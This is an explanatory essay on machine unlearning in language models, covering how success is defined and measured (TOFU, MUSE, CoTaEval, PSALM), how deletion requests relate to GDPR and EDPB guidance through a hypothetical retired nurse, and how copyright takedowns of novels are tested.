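Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, want to reserve "machine unlearning" for matching the retrained reference. Triantafillou and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, but they propose calling that goal "untraining" and keeping "unlearning" for removing a subject. A reader who sees "unlearning" elsewhere therefore has to check which reference the author had in mind.

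Yoon, Jun and No argue that a forget set defines what success would be because it is a definite list of examples. A goal like "Forget Stephen King" doesn't specify whether the model should lose his life story, the plots of his novels, quotations from them, or what it knows about the film versions. Somebody has to choose, and the choice depends on what the product is for. Yoon, Jun and No would call such goals suppression, editing or alignment (training a model to behave as its developers want).

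They also object that many tests count every drop in correct answers as progress, so a model that refuses everything scores better than the retrained reference, which may still get some answers partly right. *MUSE* compares an unlearned model's privacy score with a retrained model's, but it treats lower scores for verbatim recall and knowledge as better. WMDP doesn't use a retrained model.

Their other main example is a model trained on mathematical solutions that were used without permission. A developer could block the answers to those problems but let the model keep the general improvement in mathematics it gained from them. If the retrained reference lacks that improvement, a properly unlearned model has to lose it too, even if nobody wants the model to get worse.

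One objection Yoon, Jun and No consider is that it's enough for the model not to answer, since users are harmed only by what they can get out of it. They agree that this is often enough when the goal is to control outputs, but reply that content hidden from one set of prompts may come back under others, or after a little further training. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* makes a similar point about languages, that one working route to the information disproves a claim that nobody can recover it. But Yoon, Jun and No's reply shows only that many blocks are unreliable. If a block held under every rewording, someone who could only type questions would be no better off than with a model that had never had the information. The reply is stronger when outsiders can obtain the parameters, or when the developer promised to remove the data's influence and not just to block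 answers.

Another objection is that retraining is infeasible because it is expensive and a company may no longer have the original data or training code. Yoon, Jun and No respond that a goal stays the same even if it is hard to reach. Researchers who can't retrain should state what they compare the unlearned model with instead, or claim only that the model withholds the content.

Developers train language models in stages. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) shows that two models that go through the same stages in different orders can behave alike before unlearning and differently afterwards. Methods such as gradient ascent and NPO, in their basic form, use only the forget set and ignore that order. For simple linear models, the paper proves that two such models' predictions diverge exponentially under gradient ascent, so after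 enough steps at most one can match the retrained reference.

They also tested whether suppressing one phrasing of an answer leaves other phrasings intact. They trained a small Llama model on 40 prompts, each with two differently phrased unsafe replies and a refusal, and varied the training order in six ways. They then used gradient ascent to suppress one of the phrasings. In four of the orders, only that phrasing became unlikely. In the other two, the alternative phrasing became less likely as well. How much a method leaks under rewording can therefore depend on the order of earlier training, which the person running the method may not know. The proof doesn't cover methods that also use the retain set, and a tester can still compare any finished model with a retrained one.

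The objection to using retraining as the target is that a retrained model may not behave as people want a deployed model to. It may give a plausible false answer because it lacks the true one, or give the true one because another document contains it. Someone who asked for deletion could reasonably dislike both. Yoon, Jun and No reply that removing a dataset's influence does not guarantee accuracy or silence, and that a developer who wants silence has a different goal and should name it. Their definition remains consistent, but it means that a model can match the retrained reference perfectly and still reveal to a stranger what someone wanted hidden. Whether a deletion request covers that case is partly a legal question.

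They are more open to keeping "unlearning" as an umbrella term with qualifiers such as "data" or "behaviour", as long as each qualifier commits the author to a particular reference and to evidence that fits it.

### How TOFU compares a model with its reference

TOFU makes the retrained reference cheap to produce. Because its authors are invented, Maini and colleagues only have to fine-tune a fresh copy of an ordinary model on the authors it should remember. They then compare this copy with the unlearned model by asking both the forget-set questions and calculating a truth ratio for each:

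truth ratio = average score of five wrong answers / score of a reworded correct answer

The score of an answer is its probability raised to the power 1/n, where n is its length in tokens, so that long answers aren't at a disadvantage. One question is which genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro mainly writes in. The correct answer is "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction", and a wrong one puts "Romance" in the same sentence. If the wrong answers score 0.2 on average and the correct one scores 0.8, the ratio of wrong to correct is 0.25, so the model favours the correct answer. A ratio of 1 means that the correct answer scores the same as the average wrong one.

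Maini and colleagues reworded the correct answer because training inflates the probability of the exact sentence the model saw. If a method suppressed only that sentence, the model would still have a low truth ratio. The comparison can therefore detect some leakage through reworded answers, but not through reworded questions, because the questions keep their original wording.

Each model now has one truth ratio per question. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of ratios and gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. TOFU calls this p-value forget quality. A model trained on all the data scored about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ against the retrained reference. Above 0.05, the usual threshold, the test finds no significant difference between the two models. None of the four original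 methods reached 0.05 when forgetting two authors, and with larger forget sets the models that scored well were no longer usable. A high p-value doesn't show that the models are the same, and two authors provide only 40 questions in which to detect a difference.

*Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) shows that an improvement in forget quality can be misleading. After gradient ascent on two authors, the logarithm of the p-value rose from −20.7 to −5.0, where 0 is the best possible, yet the model still recited forget-set answers word for word. When the researchers replaced the reworded answers in the formula with the original ones, the score fell to −31. A score of −5 is still far below TOFU's threshold, so the model failed the test, but anyone who looked only at the improvement would have thought it had forgotten a great deal.

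Cho and colleagues also examined how a model answers when it lacks the information. Asked about the profession of another invented author's father, three retrained models that differed only in their random starting conditions tended to give similar guesses, including a videographer and a dermatologist in Taipei. Unlearned models repeated a single word, produced gibberish or answered that they didn't know. To compare two models, the researchers sampled 100 answers per question from each and measured how much less probable those answers were under the other model. No unlearning method produced a model as close to a retrained model as the retrained models were to one another, and gradient ascent moved the model further away as it went on.

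A model that only repeats "narratives" leaks nothing, so it has no excess leakage, even though it behaves nothing like the retrained reference. But unnatural ignorance can still reveal that something was removed. Cho and colleagues note that if an image model produces oddly style-free pictures only when asked for Van Gogh, it reveals that someone has removed Van Gogh. A chatbot would do the same if it declined to discuss one private person but answered or guessed about everyone else.

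### When nobody can retrain

Large commercial models usually have no retrained reference, so testers need a substitute. If the forget set entered during a late stage of training, the developer can repeat that stage without it. Yoon, Jun and No also suggest retraining a smaller model, or using a copy of the model saved before the forget set was introduced. Both of these probably contain less information than the true reference would. The saved copy was not trained on any of the later data, including other documents that state the same facts, so comparing the unlearned model with it would overstate excess leakage.

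Held-out data can also stand in for the missing model. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) trains the original model to respond to the forget set as it does to comparable examples it never saw. This goes wrong when the forget set shares facts with the remaining data because, as Jeung and colleagues point out, such a set won't look like unseen data even after ideal unlearning.

*Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that needs no reference model. It checks for a statistical dependence among a model's outputs that appears on examples the model was trained on but not on others. The test can show whether traces of the forget set remain, but not whether a user can get a particular fact by rewording a question.

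Even a real retrained model is an imperfect standard. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) cautions that it reflects only one of several equally valid training recipes, which is a reason to train more than one where practical. Without a retrained model, a tester can still report residual leakage, which sets an upper limit on excess leakage because a retrained model can't answer fewer than zero questions. If an unlearned model answers 1% of a thorough set of rewordings, its excess is at most 1 percentage point, but if it answers 30%, the excess could be anywhere from 0 to 30 points.

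## Deletion requests: when a reworded answer breaks the promise

Someone who asks a company to delete their data may want a promise that the data no longer shape the model, or a promise that nobody can learn this information about them from it. Retraining the model without the data keeps the first promise but not necessarily the second. A perfect output filter keeps only the second.

People rarely specify which promise they want. Bogen and colleagues point out that a request under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) might have nothing to do with a model's outputs, but a woman hiding from a former partner cares almost entirely about what the model outputs.

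### Control and confidentiality

*Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2022) compares formal standards for deletion. One of them, "deletion-as-confidentiality", taken from earlier work by Garg and others, requires that nobody else can tell whether Alice deleted her data or never supplied any. It protects her from the moment she hands the data over, even if she never asks for deletion. This standard suits private file storage but rules out a public noticeboard, where Bob can read Alice's posts before she deletes them.

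Their own standard, "deletion-as-control", lets a company use Alice's data freely until she asks for deletion. After that, the company's stored state and future behaviour must not depend on her data, except through effects the data have already had on other people. For example, if Bob has reposted Alice's words as his own, the noticeboard may keep Bob's copy.

The standard compares the real service with a fresh copy that has never dealt with Alice but receives every message that other people sent to the real one. Services make random choices, as training does, so the copy may end up in a different state. The real service passes if some ordinary set of random choices would have brought the copy to exactly the same state. Formally, if R stands for the real random choices and R′ for the alternative ones, R′ must have nearly the same probability distribution as R, within the ε and δ that earlier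 limited the gap between an unlearned and a retrained model. The two states must also match with probability at least 1 − δ.

A simplified version of one of their examples shows how a service can pass without doing anything. A counter starts at a random digit, adds each digit that people send and keeps only the last digit of the total. Alice sends 7 and then asks for deletion. If the counter now reads 4, it could just as easily have started 7 higher and never received Alice's digit, so the 4 contains no information about her. A language model that recites Alice's address is different, because training only on other people's pages would almost never produce a model that does so.

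Cohen and colleagues apply the standard to what a company stores as well as what it outputs, because the company could later publish what it has stored. An output filter fails this standard because it changes only the outputs.

Deletion-as-control is a precise form of the influence promise. Neither standard guarantees the secrecy promise, despite the name "confidentiality", because both compare the service with a world in which Alice supplied nothing but other people may still have written about her.

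### Three facts about one person

In a hypothetical case, a retired nurse named Nora Velt asks a chatbot company to delete her data. Her home address appeared only in a club's membership list, which the company deletes. Her birth year is in the list and on many other pages. Her diabetes appears nowhere, but the model guesses it from what it learned about people with similar habits. The table shows whether a reworded answer breaks each promise.

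| | "My data no longer shape the model" | "Nobody can learn this about me from it" |
|---|---|---|
| Home address | Broken | Broken |
| Birth year | Broken only if the retrained reference would answer less often | Broken |
| Guessed diabetes | Kept, if the guess doesn't depend on her data | Broken, but no deletion could prevent it |

A user asks where to send flowers for Nora Velt, and the model replies that she lives in the yellow house opposite the pharmacy in Linden Street. Neither the question nor the answer shares any wording with the membership list, but the user can now go to her door. If her town has 5,000 homes, a model that never saw the list would guess the right one about once in 5,000 attempts. An unlearned model that identifies her home in 1% of attempts does so 50 times as often, so nearly all of its residual leakage is excess leakage. Revealing only the street would also be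 a failure if it narrowed the search from 5,000 homes to 40.

This verdict holds only if the address appears nowhere else in the training data, which is hard to establish. If a neighbour copied the list onto another website, the copy would count as the neighbour's contribution under deletion-as-control. The model could then reveal the address without breaking the influence promise, even though Velt would be no safer.

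If the retrained reference gives the birth year for 90% of the rewordings and the unlearned model does the same, these answers show no excess leakage.

Velt's request may cover more than the membership list. Article 17 of the GDPR covers the erasure of "personal data concerning him or her", and it doesn't limit this to one document. If the company holds 20 pages with her birth year and her request covers all of them, the unlearned model should be compared with a model retrained without any of them. A reworded answer is then as much a failure as it was for the address. A developer who puts only the membership list in the forget set makes the test easier by reading the request narrowly. Some of the other pages may fall under an exception, for instance because the public has an interest in a news report. If the company may lawfully keep a page, an answer that comes from it isn't a failed deletion.

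A user mentions that Velt carries glucose tablets and pricks her finger before meals, and asks what might be wrong with her. The model answers "diabetes", as would a model retrained without her data. Cohen and colleagues argue that if one person has almost no influence on a result, there is nothing to remove. They have in mind differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit how much any one person's data can change the model. Suppose it limits Velt's influence to ε = 0.1, with δ = 0, and a model trained without her data would answer "diabetes" 40% of the time. A model trained with her data would then give that answer at most about 44% of the time.

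The argument would not justify revealing the address. A rise from one correct guess in 5,000 to a success rate of 50% is a 2,500-fold increase, which requires an ε of at least 7.8. One list clearly had a large influence on a model that memorised the address.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that a company which trains with differential privacy and then deletes the training data can leave the model unchanged when a deletion request arrives. They acknowledge that Thudi and others reject any definition that lets a company do nothing. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), similarly argues that differential privacy limits the data's influence in advance but does not carry out a later request. Cohen and colleagues have the better argument for a single guess like this one, because the model contains nothing of Velt's to remove.

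Cohen and colleagues recognise that their position is weaker for groups. The guarantee weakens in proportion to the number of people who leave. If 100 members of a diabetes forum each have a guarantee of ε = 0.1, the guarantee for all of them together is ε = 10, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 22,000. The company could refuse each request separately even though the model learned to recognise diabetes largely from these people. They also accept that differential privacy should not protect a company that collected data without proper consent, since a regulator may want to strip the company of every benefit from that data.

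The guess still breaks the secrecy promise if the user learns something true about Velt's health. Deleting more data about her won't prevent this, so the company would have to stop the model from guessing about any named person's health.

A tester can check whether such an answer is a guess by keeping the clues and changing the name. If the model suggests diabetes for everyone with glucose tablets, it is drawing on general knowledge. If it does so only for Nora Velt, or names her condition when given no clues, it has kept information about her, as in the address case. The tester should try several names that suggest a similar age and background, because a name can itself be a clue.

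### The European standard for anonymous models

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data protection authorities, has issued guidance on when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) requires two likelihoods to be "insignificant": that someone extracts the personal data directly from the model, and that someone obtains them through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. An assessor must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the company or another person. The likelihoods must be insignificant "for any data subject", so a low average across people isn't enough.

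This standard applies however a question is worded. If ordinary rewording brings back Velt's address, someone can obtain it by means that people are reasonably likely to use. Personal data that a model has only inferred are not exempt either. The EDPB notes that people may be able to extract personal data that are inaccurate because the model inferred them statistically.

However, the standard tests whether a model is anonymous, not whether a company has honoured a deletion request. A model could fail because it outputs someone else's details, even if it retains nothing about Velt. If a model passes, the GDPR does not apply to its operation as long as using it involves no personal data, so Velt has nothing left in it to delete. A regulator could use the standard to judge individual deletions, and it would suit the secrecy promise well, but that would be a new use.

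The EDPB confirms that people can request erasure under Article 17 when a company has processed their data unlawfully, and that authorities can order erasure without a request. An order can cover the whole dataset or the model itself, but it must be proportionate, and authorities may consider technical and financial feasibility and the risk to the people concerned. A regulator could therefore accept a measure short of retraining.

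The EDPB mentions unlearning among the safeguards a company can offer to show it has treated people fairly. For example, people could report that a model revealed their data and explain how they got it to do so, and the company could then reproduce the leak and try unlearning methods. If the company retests only the reported prompt, it won't know whether other wordings still reveal the data.

### Would the search-engine rule suit chatbots?

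Search engines have a narrower duty. In the *Costeja* case of 2014, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a search engine may have to remove links from the results for a person's name. The page itself stays online. The EDPB's June 2026 factsheet, *Search engine delisting*, confirms that the content may still appear in searches for keywords other than the name. Guidelines quoted by the European Court of Human Rights in *Hurbain v. Belgium* extend the right to variants of the name, such as family names and different spellings.

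Even for searches on a name, protection need not be perfect. In a September 2019 judgment, published in a law journal as *Google v. CNIL* (2020), the Court of Justice considered the versions of a search engine for different countries. It asked for measures that "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" people searching for the name from within the EU from reaching the links. The phrase therefore covers people who try to get round a block on a name search, but the duty does not extend to searches that use other words instead of the name.

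If the same rule applied to chatbots, a company would have to block questions that name Velt but could let the model answer questions that only describe her. This is defensible because delisting mainly prevents someone, such as an employer, from typing a name and immediately finding an old misfortune. A person who searches for a nurse acquitted after a hospital trial in 1998 already knows about the trial, and the public can still read about it. Cohen and colleagues describe delisting as hiding results from a "low-resource adversary", who makes only general searches. They admit that no existing formal definition of deletion, including theirs, takes account of effort, although the law does.

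But the reason for leaving the page online doesn't apply to a chatbot. A search engine links to a page that somebody else published. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Key Findings From the Latest 'Right To Be Forgotten' Cases*, the Court of Justice holds the search engine responsible for displaying the link when someone searches for a name, not for the personal data on the page. A chatbot company has the address in its own model, which also writes the answer. If the club has taken its list offline, the model may be the only place that still has the address.

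Read broadly, the rule would also cover rewordings that keep the person's name. "Where does Nora Velt live?" and "Where should I send flowers for Nora Velt?" would both count as searches on her name, so the company would have to block both.

A stricter reading has had some success. DIGITALEUROPE (2020), a trade association for technology companies, argued that courts in several countries had refused to extend delisting to searches that combine a name with other terms. Nearly every question to a chatbot about a person includes more than the name, so under that reading the duty would cover little more than a user typing "Nora Velt" alone, and would protect hardly anybody.

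Chatbots also make it easier to ask about a person without using their name. A search engine needs keywords that match a page, but a language model may work out who "the retired nurse who runs the rose club" is and then answer the question. Asking by description may therefore take much less effort than the search-engine rule assumes.

Velt's testimony at a public trial could reasonably stay available to people who ask about the trial. Her address has no comparable public value, and someone who can describe her may be the person she is avoiding. The company should have to keep the model from revealing her address whether a question names her or only describes her.

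### Changes under negotiation

EU governments want to rewrite parts of the GDPR and agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The changes aren't law yet. According to the German news report *Daten-Omnibus* (KIberblick, 2026), the European Parliament will probably settle its own position in February 2027, and any line could still change in the negotiations that follow.

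One proposed rule covers sensitive data, such as health records, that end up in training data by accident. KIberblick reports that a company that finds such data would have to delete them. If deletion is technically impossible, the company would have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

As KIberblick describes it, the fallback also covers questions that don't contain a name. If Velt's diagnosis had been in the training data, a reworded answer that disclosed it would break the rule. A guess based on other people's habits probably would not, because the rule concerns data that the company finds in its training material.

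Another proposed article would let companies train and run AI on the basis of a "legitimate interest", a legal ground that requires no consent. The campaign group noyb objects in *AI* (2026) that the text assumes the company's interest outweighs everybody else's. According to KIberblick, companies would still have to weigh their interest against the interests of the people affected.

This disagreement affects deletion because people can object when a company relies on a legitimate interest. For search engines, the EDPB presumes such an objection is valid, so the engine must delist the result unless it can show compelling grounds not to. A similar presumption would help Velt. The proposal mentions the right to object, but noyb points out that this right already exists and would apply anyway.

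White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments did leave the definition of personal data unchanged. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the European Commission had wanted data stripped of names not to count as personal data for any company that can't work out whose data it is. That would have reduced the data people can ask such a company to delete. KIberblick adds that part of the idea has returned in a separate article.

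Enforcement is also unsettled. Xu and colleagues note that Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, and that a court set the decision aside after OpenAI challenged it.

### The person who asks

The person most likely to look for Velt's address is someone who knows her, such as a former partner, a relative in a family dispute or an angry neighbour. This person has no technical skill or access to the model's parameters, but can spend an evening trying and needs only one correct answer. If each independent attempt has a 2% chance of revealing the address, at least one of 200 attempts is almost certain to succeed.

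A former partner of Velt's can mention her maiden name, her old hospital or her sister, any of which may bring back text that a plain question doesn't. The former partner can also recognise a plausible answer. A stranger who receives ten different addresses can't tell from those alone which is right, but could ask many more times and count the answers. If 5% of 200 answers give the true street and the others are spread across hundreds of streets, the true one will appear about ten times and each of the others perhaps once or twice.

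The EDPB standard takes this kind of person into account, because the means people are reasonably likely to use depend partly on what additional information they have and on how much time and money it would take to get more. The EDPB also accepts that a public model may need tougher testing than one only employees can use, because nobody knows who will question it or how.

Tests for deletion requests should therefore include questions that contain background details an acquaintance would know, and questions that ask for confirmation, such as whether Velt still lives in Linden Street. The tester can also ask the confirmation question about several wrong streets, because a yes to Linden Street isn't evidence of a leak if the model says yes to all the others too.

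### Why the worst-protected person counts

Suppose 1,000 people ask a company to delete their addresses. After unlearning, the model never reveals 990 of the addresses and always reveals the other ten. Average leakage is 1%, so the company could advertise a 99% success rate. But each person has a separate right to deletion, so success for 990 people doesn't make up for failing the other ten.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, showed how much average results can conceal about individual examples. In their test, an attacker receives a model and an example, and must say whether the model unlearned the example or never trained on it. If unlearning is perfect, the attacker can do no better than chance. Researchers had commonly used one decision rule for all examples, but Hayes and colleagues made a separate rule for each example by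 comparing models that had unlearned it with models that had never trained on it.

These tailored attacks were much stronger, both on an image classifier and on Google's PaLM 2 language model. They reduced or eliminated the protection that many unlearning methods had seemed to provide. Several methods made some forget-set examples harder to detect and others easier. With two of the leading methods, more than half of the examples that nobody had asked to delete leaked more after unlearning than before. A company that honours Velt's request may therefore expose one of her neighbours, so an audit should include people who made no deletion request.

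Part of the difficulty is that a model unlearns some examples faster than others, so a stopping point that suits one may leave another exposed. Hayes and colleagues tried a simple way to choose a separate stopping point for each example, but it didn't improve privacy.

The game is a limited test of deletion requests because it shows only whether an attacker can tell that the model once trained on an example, not whether anyone can get Velt's address from the model. It also tests one example at a time, though one person may appear in hundreds. A per-person audit requires grouping all the examples about each person, asking for each fact in many wordings, and reporting the worst result and the number of people whose data leaked.

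Such an audit takes many attempts. If a tester makes 300 independent attempts to get one person's address and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1% (at the usual 95% confidence level). At that rate, someone who makes 69 attempts has an even chance of getting the address. Reaching the same limit for each of 1,000 people would take 300,000 attempts. A company can save effort by testing everybody lightly and then concentrating on the people whose data seem most exposed, but it shouldn't describe the people it tested only lightly as safe.

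More recent work by Xu and colleagues also avoids averaging. They propose that a deletion passes only if the remaining influence is below a set limit for every route to the information, under every attack tested and at every later time checked. The routes matter because a chatbot may have a search index, stored documents and a memory of earlier conversations as well as a model. Even if unlearning completely removes Velt's address from the model, the chatbot could still find it in a saved copy of the membership list.

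### When forgetting is conspicuous

Unnatural ignorance can give a removal away, as in the earlier example of Van Gogh. *MUSE* has a privacy score that can detect this. It starts from A, the chance that a random passage from the forget set looks less familiar to the model than a random passage from outside the training data. To judge familiarity, the test looks at the words in a passage that the model finds least likely. The more likely the model finds even these, the more familiar the passage. The score is

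privacy score = (A for the unlearned model − A for the retrained reference) / A for the retrained reference

The retrained reference was trained on neither group of passages, so its A should be close to 0.5. If a model still retains the forget set, A is close to 0 and the score is about −100%. If unlearning has made the passages look stranger than text the model was never trained on, A approaches 1 and the score approaches +100%. The best score is 0, which means the forgotten passages look like any other unseen text.

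A high positive score means an outsider can tell that somebody tried to remove the text. If a chatbot produced nonsense only about Velt, her former partner would not learn her birth year, but might conclude that she had asked for deletion, and perhaps wonder why. This breaks deletion-as-confidentiality, which requires that nobody can tell a deleted person from one who was never in the data.

A list of people whom the chatbot must not discuss has the same drawback. It also fails deletion-as-control, because the company has to keep Velt's name to block it. The company could instead have the chatbot refuse to give any private person's home address. It would then need no list of names, and the chatbot's refusal to give Velt's address would look like its refusal to give anyone else's. But the chatbot would also refuse people with a good reason to ask.

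*MUSE*'s privacy score can't replace questions about Velt. It measures how familiar the original text looks, so it may miss a model that has lost the wording of the membership list but can still describe her house. It is also an average, so it can be perfect even when an outsider could pick out every forgotten passage. If half of those passages still look more familiar than all the unseen text and the other half look less familiar than all of it, A is 0.5. If the reference's A is also 0.5, the score is a perfect 0.

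## Copyrighted text: when other words are still copying

Revealing Nora Velt's address harms her equally in any wording, but the wording of a novel is a large part of what its author owns. Copyright protects expression, the particular form an author gives a work, but not facts or ideas. An answer in new words may therefore break a promise to Velt without giving a publisher grounds for complaint.

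Suppose Ilse Marwood, the fictional novelist from earlier sections, wrote a novel called *The Tide Clerk*. Its heroine, Odile Farr, works in a harbour office and forges the tide tables to wreck a ship carrying evidence against her brother. She then has to nurse the only survivor. The publisher complains, and a developer uses an unlearning method to try to remove the book from a chatbot's model. Three people then try out the chatbot.

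Suppose a user asks a chatbot that was meant to unlearn a Marwood novel how "that Marwood book about the harbour" opens, and it recites the first two pages. The unlearning has failed, because the answer is Marwood's own text even though the question was new. A second user asks when the novel came out and what it is about, and gets the year and a two-sentence summary. An answer like this is usually lawful. A third asks for the whole story and gets 2,000 words of new prose that retell the book chapter by chapter, with every character, quarrel and twist. Lawyers disagree about whether this is lawful. It may be non-literal copying, which means taking protected elements of a work, such as its detailed plot or characters, without its exact words.

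The earlier table sorted leaks by the wording of the question and of the answer. For copyright, the answer's column is the one that matters. A reworded question may make a text easier to get, but it doesn't affect whether the text is a copy.

Even a recited passage can be lawful. Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, list exceptions in European Union law for quotation, parody and pastiche (the open imitation of a style). The quotation exception may cover a critic who gets one line of *The Tide Clerk* from a chatbot, prints it with credit to Marwood and argues against it.

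No fixed number of words separates a summary from a retelling. American courts ask whether two works are "substantially similar" in their protected elements, while EU law protects whatever expresses "the author's own intellectual creation". Neither approach protects stock material, such as a storm in a novel about a harbour. Anyone can use the idea of a guilty woman who falls in love with her victim, but the forged tide tables and the chain of events that follows from them are closer to expression.

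### Tests that are too strict and tests that are too lenient

A test that penalises all knowledge of *The Tide Clerk* would count the two-sentence description as a leak. The knowledge score in *MUSE* works this way, since a lower score is better. Such a test suits a developer who wants to remove a whole subject, but it is stricter than copyright law.

Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, designed a test around this objection. They argue that a model should stop reproducing a news article but should still be able to say that Barack Obama was the 44th president, even if the article mentions it. They cite two US Supreme Court decisions, from 1985 and 1991, for the rule that facts cannot be copyrighted.

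CoTaEval scores copying and factual knowledge separately. Its developers trained a Llama 2 model on CNN news articles so that it would memorise them, and listed 1,000 of the articles as texts it should no longer reproduce. They then gave it the opening of each article and compared its continuation with the real one using eight measures: two for exact matches, five for near-duplicates and one for similarity in meaning. They also asked 500 factual questions about the listed articles, where a higher score is better.

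| | Comparisons won on reducing similarity (%) | Score on facts in the listed articles |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 19.6 | 40.5 |
| Instruction not to infringe copyright | 54.1 | 33.4 |
| Filter on word sequences (MemFree) | 24.8 | 36.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 30.3 | 26.9 |
| Gradient difference | 64.1 | 16.9 |
| Training to reply "I don't know" | 66.2 | 28.3 |

The middle column shows how often each method beat a randomly chosen other method on the same article and measure. This ranks the methods but doesn't measure how much text still leaks.

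Gradient difference was among the best methods at reducing similarity, but it lost more than half of the factual score. Wei and colleagues rejected any settings that kept less than 40% of that score, so the loss might otherwise have been larger. This loss would count as a success on a test that treats knowledge as leakage. For a copyright complaint, it is an unwanted side effect, because the publisher never owned those facts.

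Another method in the study looks up the listed article while the model is writing and steers the model away from it. The factual score stayed at 40.5 when the lookup didn't find the article but fell to 5.7 when it did, so the method steered the model away from the article's facts as well as its text.

A test of exact matches has the opposite weakness, because it misses copies with small changes. MemFree rejects any word or word fragment that would complete a run of six from a listed text, and the model takes its next most likely choice instead. That choice was often a misspelling or an extra space, and the model then continued the passage much as before. Wei and colleagues illustrate a near-duplicate with a paragraph about Harry Potter's family in which "sister" becomes "sibling" and "husband" becomes "spouse". A publisher would recognise the paragraph immediately, but a word-for-word search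 for the whole paragraph would find no match.

Under every method, some continuations remained very close in meaning to the original article. For copyright, this result is weaker than it looks, because a continuation that reports the same events in new words will also score high on meaning, and reporting the same events is lawful. Wei and colleagues ran this part of the study only on news. They left out books because they tested knowledge of a book by showing the model a chapter and asking for a summary, so nobody could tell whether matching text came from the model's memory or from the chapter.

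### Plot, character and voice

Fiction needs a test that checks directly for copied plot and characters. CopyBench, which Chen and others published at about the same time as CoTaEval, scores literal and non-literal copying separately. According to Scharrenberg and Sun, its results varied with how specific the prompt was and how long the output was. They also report that Jia and others (2025) later found that standard tests overstate how much a model has forgotten. A model can pass tests on the forget set and still produce material derived from it, such as fan fiction based on the book it was supposed to forget.

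Scharrenberg and Sun's own test, PSALM, uses a language model as a judge, with instructions drawn from EU copyright law and literary theory. For narrative voice, for example, the judge compares who tells the story, how close the narrator is to the characters and whose knowledge limits what the reader learns. It then picks one of five verdicts, worth 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 or 1. Specific features weigh more than generic ones, so two plots with the same unusual sequence of events score higher than two that both end in a confrontation. Four of the ten scores estimate how far an output might count as parody, pastiche, quotation or stock material.

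The experiment used Dutch literature from before 1900, which is out of copyright, as a stand-in for modern books. The researchers made about 500 pairs from works by 11 authors, each with a request for a scene and the real passage that matches it, in modern Dutch and in English. They trained a small Llama model on all the pairs, then used NPO, the gentler variant of gradient ascent, to make it forget about 130 of them (the forget set). The table shows how similar the model's outputs were to the passages in the forget set, on a scale from 0 to 1.

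| | Word overlap | Style and voice | Character, plot, scenes and setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, before training on the books | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| English, after training | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Dutch, before training on the books | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Dutch, after training | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Both languages, after unlearning | about 0.15 to 0.20 | about 0.25 to 0.35 | about 0.15 to 0.35 |

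Unlearning eliminated exact matches (the word-overlap range in the last row excludes exact matches). It reduced word overlap somewhat more than similarity of style and voice. The judge still rated some outputs "very similar" or "near-identical" to the forgotten passage, especially in their characters and settings. Testing only for exact matches would have missed these similarities.

Unlearning left less behind than the raw scores suggest, at least in English. The English model scored about 0.2 before it had trained on the books, so its score after unlearning was only 0.07 to 0.17 above that baseline for style and voice, and perhaps no higher for plot and character. In Dutch the gap was larger, at 0.17 to 0.27 for style and 0.11 to 0.31 for content.

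Even these figures may be too high, because the models didn't get the same prompts. Scharrenberg and Sun gave the original model general scenarios but gave the unlearned model the requests from its training, which mention characters, settings and events from the passages. Some of the similarity in character and setting may therefore come from the requests. They also report that no unlearned model returned to its original level, but their table for this compares unlearned models with fully trained ones, and on books the models were supposed to keep.

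On test pairs with a known verdict, each of the judge's ten scores came within 0.1 of the expected value at least 92% of the time. The judge made its largest errors on character and one other score. Scharrenberg and Sun wrote the test pairs themselves, and they caution that the results don't show what a court would decide.

They outline three positions a lawyer could take on the remaining similarity. Under strict liability, the few near-identical outputs are enough to make the developer liable and unlearning affects only the remedy, so this position calls for a worst-case measurement. A lawyer who cares about materiality would look at the drop in average similarity, from about 1.0 to about 0.3, and at whether what remains is mostly stock material, which calls for something closer to an average. Under a reasonable-efforts rule, whether the developer took serious steps matters more than any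 leakage score.

### Plot summaries in New York

A New York court has considered whether a chatbot's retelling of a novel can infringe copyright. Dozens of authors are suing OpenAI, and on 27 October 2025 Judge Sidney Stein refused to dismiss their claim that ChatGPT's outputs copy their books. According to IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025), Stein used a "more discerning observer" test, which compares only the elements that copyright protects, not stock characters or abstract ideas.

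One of the outputs was a summary of George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*. It left out many twists, but Stein found that it conveyed the feel of the novel by "parroting the plot, characters, and themes of the original". The other was an outline for a possible sequel. The law firm Loeb & Loeb reports in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) that this too could count as substantially similar, because it used Martin's setting, plot and characters. The outline contained a new story, so a test that compared it with passages from the published books might have found no match.

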